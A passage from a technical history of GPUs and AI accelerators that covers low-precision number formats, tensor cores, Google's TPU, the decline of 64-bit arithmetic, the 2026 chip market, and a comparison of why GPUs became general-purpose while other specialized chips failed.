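*Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) applies the argument to the Transformer, the type of network behind most current language models. It credits the lottery with speeding up research by concentrating effort on methods that existing machines run well, and gives AlexNet as the example. But it warns that chips optimized for Transformers could hold back alternatives such as text diffusion, which might be better but lack efficient hardware. This concern is stronger for Transformers than for AlexNet. Nvidia had designed the cards of 2012 for games and simulations, so their fit with neural networks was largely luck. Once chip makers began to design for neural networks, each new chip was likely to suit the most popular method even better.

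## Chips redesigned for AI, 2015–2026

The gaming cards that trained AlexNet in 2012 had no circuits designed for neural networks. In 2015 Google began using a chip in its data centers that ran only neural networks, and Nvidia soon began adding number formats and instructions for deep learning to its GPUs. By 2022 Nvidia's most expensive GPUs could barely render graphics. They could still run almost any parallel program, but each generation sped up matrix multiplication far more than anything else.

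### Smaller numbers

A floating-point number works like scientific notation. One bit stores the sign, several store an exponent that sets the number's scale, and the rest store its digits. The usual 32-bit format, FP32, has about 7 significant decimal digits. Neural networks rarely need that many, because each neuron adds up hundreds or thousands of products, and the small rounding errors in those products largely cancel out.

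Halving the length of every number doubles how many the memory can deliver per second. The savings inside the chip are even larger, because a multiplier combines every digit bit of one number with every digit bit of the other, so its size grows roughly with the square of the number of digit bits. Counting a leading bit that is not stored because it is almost always 1, FP32 has 24 digit bits and the 16-bit format FP16 has 11. That makes 576 combinations for FP32 and 121 for FP16, so an FP16 multiplier needs about a fifth of the circuitry.

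The table's dates for tensor cores, the matrix units described below, come from Peddie's *Part III*, an article on how GPUs became AI processors.

| Format | Exponent bits | Stored digit bits | Largest value | First Nvidia tensor cores to support it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FP16 | 5 | 10 | 65,504 | Volta, 2017 |
| INT8 (whole numbers) | none | 7 | 127 | Turing, 2018 |
| BF16 | 8 | 7 | about 3 × 10³⁸ | Ampere, 2020 |
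| FP8, precise version | 4 | 3 | 448 | Hopper, 2022 |
| FP8, wide version | 5 | 2 | 57,344 | Hopper, 2022 |
| FP4 | 2 | 1 | 6 | Blackwell, 2024 |

FP16 and BF16 both use 16 bits, but BF16 uses more of them for range and fewer for precision. Training produces many tiny corrections, and FP16 rounds a correction of 0.00000001 to zero. BF16 has the same range as FP32, so it keeps the correction, but with only two or three significant digits. Nvidia (2022) built both versions of FP8 into its Hopper chips because some calculations need more digits and others need more range. Nvidia's Transformer Engine, a combination of software and hardware, chooses between 8 and 16 bits in each layer of a network.

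Ignoring sign, FP4 can represent only eight values: 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6. Nvidia's version, NVFP4, makes this usable by giving each group of 16 numbers a shared scale. If four of the weights in a group are 0.11, −0.32, 0.05 and 0.60, and the scale is 0.1, dividing by the scale gives 1.1, −3.2, 0.5 and 6. The nearest available values are 1, −3, 0.5 and 6, so the chip calculates as if the weights were 0.1, −0.3, 0.05 and 0.6. The scale takes 8 bits, which adds half a bit to each of the 16 numbers. At 4.5 bits per number, a network needs about 3.6 times less memory than in FP16, close to the factor of 3.5 that Peddie gives.

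Short numbers cause more trouble in sums than in products. For example, an FP16 total that grows by 1 at a time gets stuck at 2,048. Chip designers therefore build hardware that multiplies short numbers but adds the products in a longer format. During training, programs often keep a 32-bit copy of each weight so that tiny corrections can accumulate. Steinkraus and his colleagues had lost such corrections on their 24-bit Radeon. Running a finished network, called inference, involves no such corrections, so it tolerates much shorter numbers.

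### Tensor cores

A processor uses energy to fetch and decode each instruction and collect its inputs. On a Kepler GPU from 2012, the most complex arithmetic instruction was a multiply–add, which does two operations. The 32 threads in a warp already shared the energy used for fetching and decoding, but each instruction still did only two operations per thread.

Nvidia's Volta design of 2017 introduced the tensor core, a unit that multiplies two 4×4 matrices and adds the product to a third in one instruction. The Geometry Engine used a matrix of the same size to place vertices in 1982. Each of the 16 entries in the tensor core's result takes four multiplications and four additions, so one instruction does 128 operations.

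Suppose the control work for an instruction uses 20 units of energy and each arithmetic operation uses 1. A multiply-add then uses 22 units for 2 operations, or 11 per operation. The matrix instruction uses 148 units for 128 operations, or about 1.2 per operation. Control's share of the energy falls from 91 percent to 14 percent. Dally and colleagues call the remaining overhead negligible and conclude that tensor cores combine the flexibility of a programmable chip with the efficiency of a specialized one.

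The forward pass of the layer in the previous section, with 2,500 inputs, 2,000 neurons and a batch of 128 images, takes 640 million multiply-adds. A program can cut the matrices into 4×4 blocks and do the same work with 10 million matrix operations. The Volta V100 had 640 tensor cores, each of which could do 128 arithmetic operations a cycle. At 1.53 billion cycles a second, together they could do about 125 trillion operations a second. Peddie compares this with 15.7 trillion for the chip's general arithmetic and calls the lower figure 64-bit performance, but it must be the 32-bit figure, because Dally and colleagues give 7.8 trillion for 64 bits.

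Tensor cores don't speed up work that can't be expressed as matrix multiplication, such as sorting. They also make part of the GPU fixed-function again, because a programmer can choose the number format and supply the matrices but can't change what the unit does with them. This fits the cycle Myer and Sutherland called the wheel of reincarnation, since a special-purpose unit has been added to a processor that began as a special-purpose unit itself.

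### Where a 317-fold gain came from

According to Dally and colleagues, single-GPU inference performance rose 317-fold between Nvidia's Kepler in 2012 and Ampere in 2020, more than doubling every year. The figure compares Kepler's peak rate of just under 4 trillion FP32 operations a second with Ampere's 1,248 trillion INT8 operations a second. Doubling every two years, the pace people usually associate with Moore's law, would have given a 16-fold increase.

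Nvidia's published speeds allow a rough breakdown:

| Cause | Factor | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| More and faster ordinary units | 4.95 | FP32 peak rose from 3.94 to 19.5 trillion |
| Matrix instructions | 8 | FP16 tensor cores are 16 times as fast as ordinary FP32 units, and half-length numbers account for 2 of that |
| Smaller numbers | 4 | FP32 to FP16, then FP16 to INT8 |
| Skipping zeros | 2 | Ampere's sparse instructions |

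The four factors multiply to 317. The split between matrix instructions and smaller numbers is somewhat arbitrary. The ordinary units of the Ampere A100 run FP16 four times as fast as FP32, and measured from that FP16 rate, matrix instructions contribute a factor of 4 and smaller numbers a factor of 8. Either way, changes made for neural networks account for a factor of 64, and a scientist whose FP32 program used no matrix units gained a factor of about 5.

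The factor for skipping zeros needs the most qualification. Ampere can skip half the multiplications if two of every four neighboring weights are zero. Networks don't normally have this pattern, so developers have to set the smallest weights to zero and then train the network further to restore its accuracy. Dally and colleagues report no loss of accuracy on a wide range of networks. Without this pruning and retraining, the gain was 158-fold.

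Performance kept rising after 2020. Nvidia attributes the Hopper H100's roughly sixfold gain over the A100 to 22 percent more processors, tensor cores twice as fast, another factor of 2 from FP8, and a clock about 1.3 times as fast. Nvidia gives its 2026 Rubin GPU an FP4 peak of 50,000 trillion operations a second for inference, about 40 times the A100's 1,248 trillion. Part of this increase comes from putting two large pieces of silicon in one package, and another factor of 2 comes from halving the width of the numbers again. Little more can be gained this way, since a 4-bit number can be halved only twice more. Dally and colleagues expected in 2021 that annual performance growth would eventually fall from over 100 percent to about 35 percent.

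Memory speed grew much more slowly than arithmetic speed. The A100 can do 156 trillion FP16 multiply-adds a second but read only 1 trillion FP16 numbers from memory, so it needs 156 multiply-adds per number to run at full speed, compared with 8 for the G80. The layer above needs a batch of about 180 images to reach 156. A language model generating text for a single user produces one word or part of a word at a time and uses most of its weights just once for each, so it reaches less than 1 percent of the A100's peak. Companies that run language models therefore process many users' requests together.

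### Google's TPU

Google's engineers instead designed a chip only for neural networks, the Tensor Processing Unit (TPU). In 2013 they estimated that if people used voice search for three minutes a day, the company would need to double its data centers' computing power. They designed the TPU in 15 months, and Google put it into service in 2015. *In-Datacenter Performance Analysis of a Tensor Processing Unit* (Jouppi, Young and colleagues, 2017) describes the results.

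The core of the TPU is a grid of 256 by 256 multipliers for 8-bit numbers. The chip loads one weight into each multiplier and holds it there while inputs pass through. Inputs enter at the left edge and move one place to the right every cycle, while sums move down the columns. Each input passes through 256 multipliers, so the chip reads it once and uses it 256 times. Engineers call this a systolic array because the data moves in regular beats. At 700 million cycles a second, the 65,536 multipliers do 92 trillion operations a second, counting each multiplication and each addition separately. The chip has no caches or branch prediction circuits. Like the Geometry Engine, it receives instructions from another processor, in this case a server's CPU.

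Google compared the TPU with two other chips it used in its data centers, an Intel Haswell server CPU and one of the two GPUs on an Nvidia K80 card. The test used six neural networks that represented 95 percent of Google's inference work.

| | Intel Haswell CPU | Nvidia K80, one chip | TPU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peak, trillions of operations a second | 1.3 (FP32) | 2.8 (FP32) | 92 (8-bit) |
| Memory bandwidth, billions of bytes a second | 51 | 160 | 34 |
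| Average speed, weighted by Google's use | 1 | 1.9 | 29 |

The TPU was about 15 times as fast as the GPU, and Jouppi and colleagues reported that it did 30 to 80 times as much work per watt as the CPU and GPU. One reason was that users were waiting, so one of the main networks had to answer within 7 milliseconds, which limited the batch size. At that limit, the GPU reached only 37 percent of its maximum throughput, while the TPU reached 80 percent.

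The result was impressive, but the K80 used the Kepler design of 2012 and had no fast 8-bit arithmetic. Nvidia replied in 2017 that its newer P40 was twice as fast as the TPU at inference within 10 milliseconds. The TPU was also limited by its memory bandwidth of 34 billion bytes a second. To reach its peak speed, it had to do about 1,350 multiply-adds for every weight it read, and four of the six networks required fewer. Google's engineers calculated that the K80's type of memory would have tripled the TPU's achieved speed.

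Google's second TPU, announced in 2017, could train networks, which the first could not. It used BF16, a format that Google had developed for training and Nvidia later adopted. TPUs and Nvidia's GPUs have since become much more alike. Google lists its 2025 Ironwood TPU with a peak of 4,600 trillion FP8 operations a second, 192 billion bytes of memory and a bandwidth of 7.4 trillion bytes a second. An Nvidia Blackwell GPU of the same period has a peak of about 5,000 trillion operations a second, a similar amount of memory and a bandwidth of 8 trillion bytes a second, so the earlier factor of 15 has disappeared, at least on paper.

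Google and Nvidia also design whole systems rather than single chips. Google links up to 9,216 Ironwood chips directly. Nvidia sells Vera Rubin as a rack of 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs, and describes the data center, rather than the server, as the unit of computing. The choice between a TPU and a GPU now depends more on software, supply and price than on how fast either chip multiplies matrices.

Much smaller AI chips spread at the same time. Apple put a Neural Engine into its A11 phone processor in 2017, mainly to recognize faces and improve photographs. It did 600 billion operations a second, about a two-hundredth of the V100's peak, but Peddie explains that it ran on milliwatts where the phone's GPU would have used watts. PC processors got similar units from 2023. Specialized chips have already beaten GPUs for small tasks that run all day on a battery.

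### What data-center GPUs lost

Nvidia's engineers made room for matrix units partly by leaving out other hardware. Nvidia says the H100 is primarily for AI, scientific computing and data analysis, "but not graphics processing", and that only 4 of its 132 processors can run vertex, geometry and pixel shaders. TechPowerUp lists no support on the H100 for DirectX, OpenGL or Vulkan, the main graphics interfaces, though the chip runs CUDA and OpenCL. AMD had gone further in 2020 with its MI100, from which, Peddie reports, it removed all the rendering hardware, including the circuits that fill triangles.

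HotHardware's *NVIDIA Launches Hopper H100, World's Largest AI And Compute Accelerator* described the H100 as a sign that Nvidia was giving up its policy of one design at a time. Nvidia's description of the gaming chips in the later Blackwell generation shows that they still have ray-tracing hardware, along with new circuits for detailed geometry. They also have tensor cores, which let games draw each image at low resolution and run a neural network to fill in the detail, so a feature introduced for AI is also used in graphics.

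The loss of double precision, or 64-bit arithmetic, matters more to scientists, who had asked for the feature in the years before Fermi. Hardwareluxx's *Rubin HPC* (2026) lists the 64-bit speeds of each generation. The table adds each chip's speed in its fastest low-precision format, excluding any gain from skipping zeros. All speeds are in trillions of operations a second.

| GPU | 64-bit, ordinary units | 64-bit, matrix multiplication | Fastest floating-point format | Ratio to ordinary 64-bit |
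|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100, 2020 | 9.7 | 19.5 | 312 (FP16) | 32 |
| H100, 2022 | 34 | 67 | 2,000 (FP8) | 59 |
| Blackwell B200, 2024 | 37 | 37 | 10,000 (FP4) | 270 |
| Blackwell Ultra B300, 2025 | 1.25 | 1.25 | 15,000 (FP4) | 12,000 |
| Rubin, 2026 | 33 | 200 (emulated) | 35,000 (FP4) | 1,060 |

The corresponding ratio on Fermi was 2. Blackwell Ultra is the extreme case, with a double-precision peak about an eighth of the A100's and only about a third higher than the speed each GPU-CPU pair in the Titan supercomputer reached in 2012.

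Rubin partly makes up for this with emulation, which builds a precise result from several imprecise ones. Schoolchildren who know only single-digit products can multiply 23 by 14 in the same way. They calculate 2 × 1, 2 × 4, 3 × 1 and 3 × 4, shift each result to its proper place, and add 200, 80, 30 and 12 to get 322. The GPU splits each 64-bit number into short pieces, multiplies the pieces in several passes through the tensor cores and combines the results. Nvidia claims this method reaches 150 trillion operations a second on Blackwell and 200 trillion on Rubin. It works only for matrix multiplication, and Clubic's *Avec Rubin HPC, NVIDIA dévoile un monstre de plus de 50 000 cœurs* (2026) cautions that it can't replace real 64-bit hardware in every scientific program.

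For other programs, Nvidia argues that memory speed is the limit anyway, so a chip needs only enough 64-bit units to keep up with its memory. Dally and colleagues say that a typical scientific program moves 1 to 4 bytes for each 64-bit operation, which means 2 to 8 operations for each 8-byte number. By that measure, Nvidia's argument holds for Rubin, which reads 22 trillion bytes a second, or 2.75 trillion such numbers, and can do 12 operations on each. (Another Nvidia page gives a bandwidth of 19.2 trillion bytes a second, which makes it nearly 14.) The argument fails for Blackwell Ultra, which can read 1 trillion numbers a second but do only 1.25 operations on each, so its arithmetic would limit the speed of almost every program of this kind.

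Supercomputer centers have responded by turning to other chipmakers. AMD's MI430X, due in 2027, has a claimed speed of 288 trillion 64-bit operations a second without emulation. Oak Ridge, the home of Titan, has chosen it for its next large machine, and Clubic reports that a French supercomputer will use it too. In November 2026 Nvidia announced Rubin HPC, a separate GPU for science and engineering, to arrive in 2028. Graphics, AI and simulation, which shared one chip design around 2010, will soon each have their own. Rubin HPC will have hardware to speed up sparse data and more than 50,000 ordinary arithmetic units, compared with Rubin's 28,672. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia announces Rubin HPC GPU with 'record number of CUDA cores'* (2026) notes that the company did not disclose its 64-bit speed. Nvidia seems to be promoting even this chip partly for AI. *NVIDIA Announces Rubin HPC GPU At SC26*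 (2026) quotes Ian Buck, who wrote Brook as a student and is now a vice president at Nvidia, on its use by AI agents that run simulations to test their ideas.

Chipmakers can also cut back AI hardware when developers move away from it. INT8 was the main format for inference in 2018, and the H100 runs it at 2,000 trillion operations a second. Developers have largely moved to FP8 and FP4, so Rubin runs INT8 at only 250 trillion, according to Wccftech's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin achieves 40 million times more compute in 10 years*.

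### What they kept

Data-center GPUs are still programmable parallel computers of the kind Nvidia introduced in 2006, with threads, warps, shared memory and barriers, and programmers use CUDA. The number of streaming multiprocessors has grown from 16 in the G80 to 132 in the H100, 160 in Blackwell Ultra (according to Nvidia) and 224 in Rubin. (Dally and Hanrahan give 384 for the Blackwell B200, but Nvidia's technical documents list no more than 160 for data-center GPUs of that generation.) Some additions have nothing to do with neural networks. The H100 has instructions for dynamic programming, a method that solves a large problem by reusing the answers to smaller ones, and Nvidia says they make comparing gene sequences up to seven times faster.

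The saxpy kernel from 2007 illustrates how GPUs can still run a wide range of programs, though some now use a much smaller share of the chip's peak speed. With minor changes at most, the kernel will run on a Rubin GPU. It moves 12 bytes and does two operations for each element, so at 22 trillion bytes a second it reaches about 3.7 trillion operations a second, about 250 times its speed on the G80. But it uses only about 0.01 percent of Rubin's peak, down from 4 percent of the G80's. Buyers who mainly run programs like this one pay for a lot of hardware they can't use.

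### The market in late 2026

Nvidia had revenue of $115.8 billion in the quarter that ended on October 25, 2026. Data centers accounted for $107.6 billion of that, or 93 percent, including sales of networking equipment and CPUs as well as GPUs. The company's graphics segment brought in $9.8 billion, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (2026). Game players, who had paid for the development of scientific GPUs around 2010, were a minor part of the business by 2026.

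Nvidia's largest customers also compete with it. Hyperscale companies, which run the biggest cloud services, bought $60.1 billion of its data-center products in that quarter, and Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta all design their own AI chips. Google long kept TPUs for itself and for customers who rented them through its cloud. In October 2025 Anthropic, the AI company that makes Claude, announced that it would use up to a million of them. Broadcom, which helps Google design the chips, said in December that Anthropic had ordered $10 billion worth of complete TPU racks. By then, Amazon had installed nearly 500,000 of its Trainium2 chips for Anthropic's use.

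OpenAI is the clearest example of an AI laboratory with its own chip design. In October 2025, it and Broadcom announced a plan to install custom chips that would draw 10 gigawatts of power, starting in the second half of 2026 and finishing by the end of 2029. The companies did not have to show a working chip to announce this plan.

Other companies sell chips only for inference. Groq, whose founder had worked on the first TPU, keeps a model's weights in fast memory on the chip. This gets around the memory limit that leaves a GPU mostly idle when it serves one user, but each chip holds so little that a large model needs hundreds of them. Nvidia licensed Groq's technology in December 2025 and hired its founder. In March 2026, it added an inference accelerator called Groq 3 LPX to its Vera Rubin platform. Nvidia is the leading seller of programmable GPUs, but it evidently thinks a more specialized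 chip does part of the job better.

### Can programmable GPUs keep their place?

Dally and colleagues argue that a GPU is the ideal place for specialized hardware. It already has fast memory, connections to other chips and a programming system, so a designer can add a matrix unit as one more instruction and leave the rest unchanged. If the remaining control overhead is as small as in the example above, a dedicated chip that eliminated it would save only about 14 percent of the energy for arithmetic. Dally and Keckler both work for Nvidia, which sells these GPUs, but their argument is sound, and the nearly equal peak speeds of Ironwood and Blackwell are consistent with it.

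Peddie, an industry analyst, attributes the failure of Intel's Xeon Phi in AI largely to software, because researchers' programs already ran on CUDA and they had little reason to move them. Programmable chips can also run new kinds of network as researchers invent them. In 2024 the startup Etched announced a chip that runs only Transformers, and that chip would be nearly worthless if researchers switched to another kind of network.

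John Hennessy and David Patterson made the best-known case for custom chips in *A New Golden Age for Computer Architecture* (2019). They argued that general-purpose processors were improving only slowly, so most further gains would have to come from chips designed for one field, and they used the TPU as a main example. Hennessy is chairman of Google's parent company and Patterson works at Google, which makes the kind of chip they recommend. Their argument is stronger against CPUs than against GPUs that contain tensor cores.

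The TPU's history is evidence against part of the insurance argument. Plain layered networks and LSTMs, an older type of network for speech and text, made up about 90 percent of the work in Google's 2017 tests. Transformers have since replaced most LSTMs, and TPUs run transformers well because both kinds of network consist mainly of matrix multiplications. A chip specialized for that operation has thus stayed useful as network designs changed, though building the structure of a particular network into a chip is much riskier.

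Nvidia's high prices are probably the more serious threat to its business. Its gross margin was 74.8 percent in the October quarter, so goods it sold for $100 cost about $25 to produce. A company that needs hundreds of thousands of chips can save money with its own design even if that design is less efficient than Nvidia's. The software barrier also matters less to such a company, because it runs a few very large programs and can pay engineers to adapt them. Anthropic already uses TPUs, Trainium chips and Nvidia GPUs for its models.

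GPUs have continued to sell well so far. Nvidia's data-center revenue more than doubled in the year to October 2026. Tom's Hardware reports that sales to hyperscale companies grew by 71 percent and sales to all other data-center customers by 195 percent. The slower growth among hyperscale companies is consistent with their moving some work to their own chips, although the other customers also started from a much smaller base. Custom chips are most likely to take over large, stable jobs at a handful of companies. Smaller buyers, and researchers who don't yet know what they will need to run next, have better reasons to keep paying for a chip they can program.

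## Why graphics chips became general when other specialized chips did not

Most chips built for one kind of work never find a second one. GPUs spread from games to simulation and then to AI, and writers on the subject give five main reasons:

- Graphics itself needed programmable hardware, because developers kept wanting new effects.
- Other fields used the same kind of arithmetic.
- Game sales paid for development.
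- Publicly funded research supplied the ideas and trained the people.
- CPUs stopped getting faster quickly, so people with heavy calculations had to look elsewhere.

GPUs met all five conditions to some degree, so their history alone can't show which conditions mattered. Chips that met only some of them are more informative. Four useful examples are the neural-network chips of around 1990, Ageia's physics card, the Cell processor, and Larrabee, a general processor that Intel tried to adapt for graphics.

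### Evidence for the five explanations

Researchers had been inventing new graphics methods almost weekly since the 1970s, according to Computer Graphics World's *The Evolution of the GPU* (2018), but fixed-function chips could not use them. Ian Buck told The Next Platform that the first shaders had only four to eight instructions but ran on a million pixels, 60 times a second. At eight instructions per pixel, that is 480 million instructions per second, so even tiny programs justified a fast parallel processor. This explanation is incomplete, because new methods were also appearing in the late 1980s, when IBM's fixed-function card undercut its programmable competitors. The demand for flexibility changed PC hardware only after transistors became cheap enough to make chips programmable without giving up much speed.

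The case for shared arithmetic is stronger. Thompson and Spanuth (2018), in *The Decline of Computers as a General Purpose Technology*, list four properties that make a calculation suitable for special hardware. It has many independent parts, its steps are predictable, it needs few memory accesses for each operation, and it tolerates low precision. Graphics has most of these properties, and so do many other calculations. In 2017 Nvidia claimed speedups over CPUs of 5 times for a plasma physics program, 6 to 34 times for three molecular dynamics programs, and more than 35 times for AlexNet. (A seller's figures probably flatter the product.)

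Database transactions lack these properties. The market is huge, but an expert told Thompson and Spanuth that there was still no widely used specialized chip for them. If an account holds $125 and two customers each try to withdraw $100 at the same moment, a chip that checks both requests in parallel may approve both. The requests also arrive unpredictably.

For a long time, video game players bought far more graphics chips than all other customers did. Computer Graphics World estimated that players bought more than 50 million graphics boards a year, plus 20 million laptops and 25 million consoles, while data centers and supercomputers took fewer than a million GPUs in 2017. Thompson and Spanuth put the fixed cost of a specialized chip at about $80 million with the newest manufacturing technology. That is $1.60 per chip when spread across 50 million boards and $80 per chip when spread across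 a million. The real gap was smaller because a year's boards use several designs, but players clearly paid for most of the development.

Dally and Hanrahan argue that public research was important, and the movement of people from Stanford to Nvidia supports their argument. It is still unclear whether the chips that failed had less help of this kind.

CPU progress slowed after about 2004, when technical limits meant that smaller transistors no longer allowed higher clock speeds. According to the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, CPU performance per dollar improved by 48 percent a year in 2000–2004, 29 percent in 2004–2008 and 8 percent in 2008–2013. Over ten years, 48 percent a year compounds to a factor of 50 and 8 percent to a factor of about 2. However, the slowdown does not easily explain why graphics chips became general, because the first researchers moved their calculations to graphics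 cards between 2001 and 2003, while CPUs were still improving fast.

### Bell Labs' neural-network chips

A group at Bell Labs spent a decade designing chips for the calculation that later made GPUs essential to AI. Yann LeCun, who joined the group in 1988 and developed the first convolutional network there, describes the work in *Deep Learning Hardware* (LeCun, 2019). In 1986 the group built a tiny 12-by-12 grid of resistors that used electric currents to multiply a matrix by a list of numbers. It was not programmable, and the circuits that carried signals in and out were so large that shrinking the resistors was pointless.

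A later chip, ANNA, had 64 neurons with 64 weights each. It stored weights with 6 bits of precision and neuron outputs with 3, and could do 4 billion multiply–adds a second. It ran a convolutional network with 130,000 connections in about a millisecond, about 500 times faster than the best workstations. It read handwritten zip codes about as accurately as they did. At that speed, it did about 130 million multiply–adds a second, only about 3 percent of its peak. LeCun concludes that the performance of the whole system matters much more than raw speed.

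CPUs were improving by about 52 percent a year, so a 500-fold lead should have lasted about 15 years. But within two years, engineers ran the same kind of network just as fast on FPGAs, chips whose circuits users can rearrange after manufacture. ANNA and a sister chip, Net32k, were nearly used commercially to read envelopes and bank checks, but the developers chose software on programmable signal processors instead. The networks themselves did well, and by the late 1990s the group's system was reading 10 to 20 percent of all US checks.

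ANNA therefore had a large speed advantage and a real application. It lacked flexibility, enough precision for most other work, and a market big enough to pay for a successor. LeCun thinks inflexibility was one reason that specialized neural-network hardware generally failed. In his view, GPUs later succeeded because they were widely available, general-purpose and programmable, and had good software.

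### Ageia's physics card

Ageia sold a card that calculated how objects in games fall, collide and break. According to Hackaday's *Retrogadgets the Ageia PhysX Card* (2024), it cost about $300 and had 125 million transistors, less than a fifth as many as the G80. Several of Ageia's founders had worked at Nvidia, so the company had experience with this kind of hardware.

Wilson (2008), in *NVIDIA Acquires AGEIA*, explains why AGEIA's physics card failed. Few players owned one, so developers could not make a game that depended on it. They used it for extra debris and particles, which players could do without. Players therefore had little reason to buy the card, so developers still had no reason to rely on it. The first 3D graphics cards had faced the same problem, but anybody could see that they improved the picture.

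Ageia claimed that its chip handled calculations that depend on one another better than any other hardware. Wilson thought this was probably true but didn't matter, because a GPU was good enough for the debris and particles that developers used. Nvidia agreed to buy Ageia in February 2008, for a rumored $150 million according to *Nvidia's Ageia Purchase* in Tom's Hardware. It had little interest in the chip and wanted the physics software, which it planned to move to CUDA. GPUs took over game physics from a specialized chip that was probably better at it, because players already had GPUs in their computers.

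### The Cell processor

IBM, Sony and Toshiba designed Cell for highly parallel work, and in 2006 it became the main processor of Sony's PlayStation 3. On paper it met nearly every condition. It had a large game market, its fast arithmetic suited science, and it arrived just as CPU progress was slowing. According to Computer Graphics World, it was also among the designs inspired by Dally's university research on stream processing.

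Cell was hard to program. *Larrabee* (Seiler, Carmean and colleagues, 2008) describes it as one ordinary core plus a set of fast ones, each with its own small memory. Programmers had to write commands to copy data into and out of that memory. CUDA programmers also copied data into shared memory for the best speed, but a beginner's kernel could read directly from the card's main memory and still work.

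Thompson and Spanuth report that the partners discontinued the line after three years, in part because of this difficulty. Cell also never took over graphics, the job that paid for GPUs. Entropc (2007), a blog written partly from Nvidia's point of view, called Cell ineffectual as a graphics processor and said this was why the PlayStation 3 had a separate graphics chip. A console also keeps the same processor for years, so its sales can pay for one design but don't reward a more flexible version every year or two, as the PC graphics card market did.

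ClearSpeed, a smaller company whose highly parallel chips had no game market, had to downsize after three years because of low sales.

### Larrabee

GPUs were taking a growing share of what PC makers spent on chips, according to IEEE Computer Society's *Intel's Fourth Graphics Attempt*, and in 2005 Intel started a project to build a competitor out of CPU cores. Intel assumed that CPUs and GPUs were becoming the same thing, according to TechRadar's *Where it all went wrong for Intel's Larrabee*.

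Seiler and colleagues supported Larrabee's design by comparing Intel's two-core CPU of the time with a hypothetical chip that had ten simpler cores with 16-wide vector units, in about the same area and with the same power. The CPU could do 8 vector operations per clock cycle and the simpler cores could do 160, though each would run a single thread at up to half the speed. Larrabee kept fixed circuits for textures but filled triangles and blended colors in software, so programmers could change almost any step of the pipeline. It also ran Intel's standard x86 instructions, which made it far more familiar to programmers than a GPU.

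Larrabee ran hundreds of DirectX games, according to PC Perspective's *Intel Larrabee Post Mortem by Tom Forsyth* (2016), which is based on an account by one of the chip's designers. In a demonstration in late 2009, it multiplied matrices at a trillion operations a second. A few weeks later, Intel announced that the hardware and software were behind schedule and that it would not sell Larrabee as a graphics card. The blog Perils of Parallel (2010) blamed a shortage of memory bandwidth and probably the cost of software. PC Perspective's *Intel admits Larrabee was impractical and power hungry* (2010) covers a later explanation from Intel's Tom Piazza.

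Larrabee was programmable and had suitable arithmetic, a rich parent company and links to the same research as Nvidia. Pat Hanrahan, who led the Brook project, co-wrote the Larrabee paper. But the project never produced graphics hardware good enough for players to buy, so it had no money coming in from them. Intel sold a later version to scientists as Xeon Phi, which lost to GPUs in AI.

### What the comparison supports

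The table adds ease of programming to the original five conditions, because it was important in several of the cases.

| Condition | GPU | Bell Labs chips | PhysX card | Cell | Larrabee |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buyers paid for more flexibility | yes | no | no | little sign of it | never on sale to players |
| Arithmetic useful in other fields | yes | barely, too imprecise | probably | yes | yes |
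| Sales that paid for successors | yes | no | no | partly, from one console | no, Intel's other products paid |
| University research | yes | unclear | unclear | yes | yes |
| Slower CPU progress | yes, but after the start | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Easy to program | fairly, from 2007 | no | for physics only | no | more than a GPU |
| Result | became general | dropped | software moved to GPUs | discontinued | became Xeon Phi |

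The GPU, Cell and Larrabee all benefited from university research and slower CPU progress, so these factors do not explain why the GPU did better. Either may still have been necessary, since no chip in the table became general without them, but the table can't show what would have happened to GPUs if Stanford had never worked on stream processing. Suitable arithmetic also looks necessary, as the databases suggest, but Cell and Larrabee had that too.

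The comparison best supports the explanation that GPUs became general because many customers both wanted them already for graphics and kept paying for more flexible ones. Each improvement in shaders sold more cards, and scientists could use the improved chips too. Larrabee, by contrast, had to succeed in graphics as a fully programmable chip from the start, with no revenue from earlier versions.

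The effects of these two conditions are hard to separate, because the GPU had both and no other chip in the table clearly had either. Phones offer a little evidence, since their special circuits for wireless connections, security and navigation sell in enormous numbers but have not become general processors. Those circuits mostly carry out fixed standards, so phone buyers gain little from programmable versions. High sales are therefore probably not enough unless the original task keeps changing.

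The table also can't separate the effects of good software from those of high sales. Cell's partners might have made it easier to program if more people had wanted to program it, and Nvidia could afford to give CUDA away because it sold millions of cards. Five cases are also few for assessing six conditions, especially when the failed chips are well known because they failed. AMD's GPUs met nearly all the same conditions as Nvidia's and also became general, so differences between the two companies may explain which one won the market but not why the technology spread.

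### When a specialized chip pays for itself

Thompson and Spanuth put speed, sales and CPU progress into one model. They count the GPU as a specialized processor and the CPU as the universal one. A buyer can spend a sum on one specialized chip or on a series of CPUs, each better than the last. The specialized chip is worth buying if its speedup over today's CPU is at least S:

```
S = ((1 + λ)^T − 1) / (T × ln(1 + λ))

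T = (m / 2) × (1 + F / (κ × N))
```

Here λ is the CPU's yearly improvement, and T is the number of years the buyer could stay supplied with CPUs for the price of one specialized chip. The buyer uses each CPU for m years, which Thompson and Spanuth set at 4. F is the fixed cost of developing the specialized chip, $30 million with older manufacturing technology. N is the number of chips sold, and κ is the $50 it costs to produce each one. The 2 in the second formula comes from assuming that each CPU carries another $50 of fixed costs. Both kinds of chip have the same markup.

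The first formula gives the average speed of the improving CPUs over T years, relative to the speed of today's CPUs. The specialized chip's speed is fixed, so it has to match that average.

Suppose a company sells 167,000 specialized chips. Each costs $230, made up of $180 in fixed costs and $50 in production costs, while a CPU costs $100. The price of one specialized chip therefore buys 2.3 CPUs, which last 9.2 years when used one after another. If CPUs improve by 48 percent a year, their average speed over that time is about 10 times that of today's CPU, so the specialized chip must be about that fast to match them. If CPUs improve by only 8 percent a year, it needs to be only about 1.5 times as fast as today's CPU.

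The table shows how many chips a company must sell for a given speedup to be worthwhile. The last two columns give the value of T that the formula implies for those volumes.

| Speedup | Chips needed, CPUs improving 48% a year | Chips needed, 8% a year | T at 48% | T at 8% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 83,000 | 15,000 | 16 years | 82 years |
| 10 | 167,000 | 27,000 | 9 years | 46 years |
| 2 | 1,000,000 | 81,000 | 3 years | 17 years |

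Nobody keeps a chip for 82 years or plans CPU purchases that far ahead, so the volumes for 8 percent are more useful as a sign of the direction of the effect than as estimates. The direction makes sense because an expensive specialized chip needs a long time to earn back its cost, and it has more time to do so when CPUs improve slowly.

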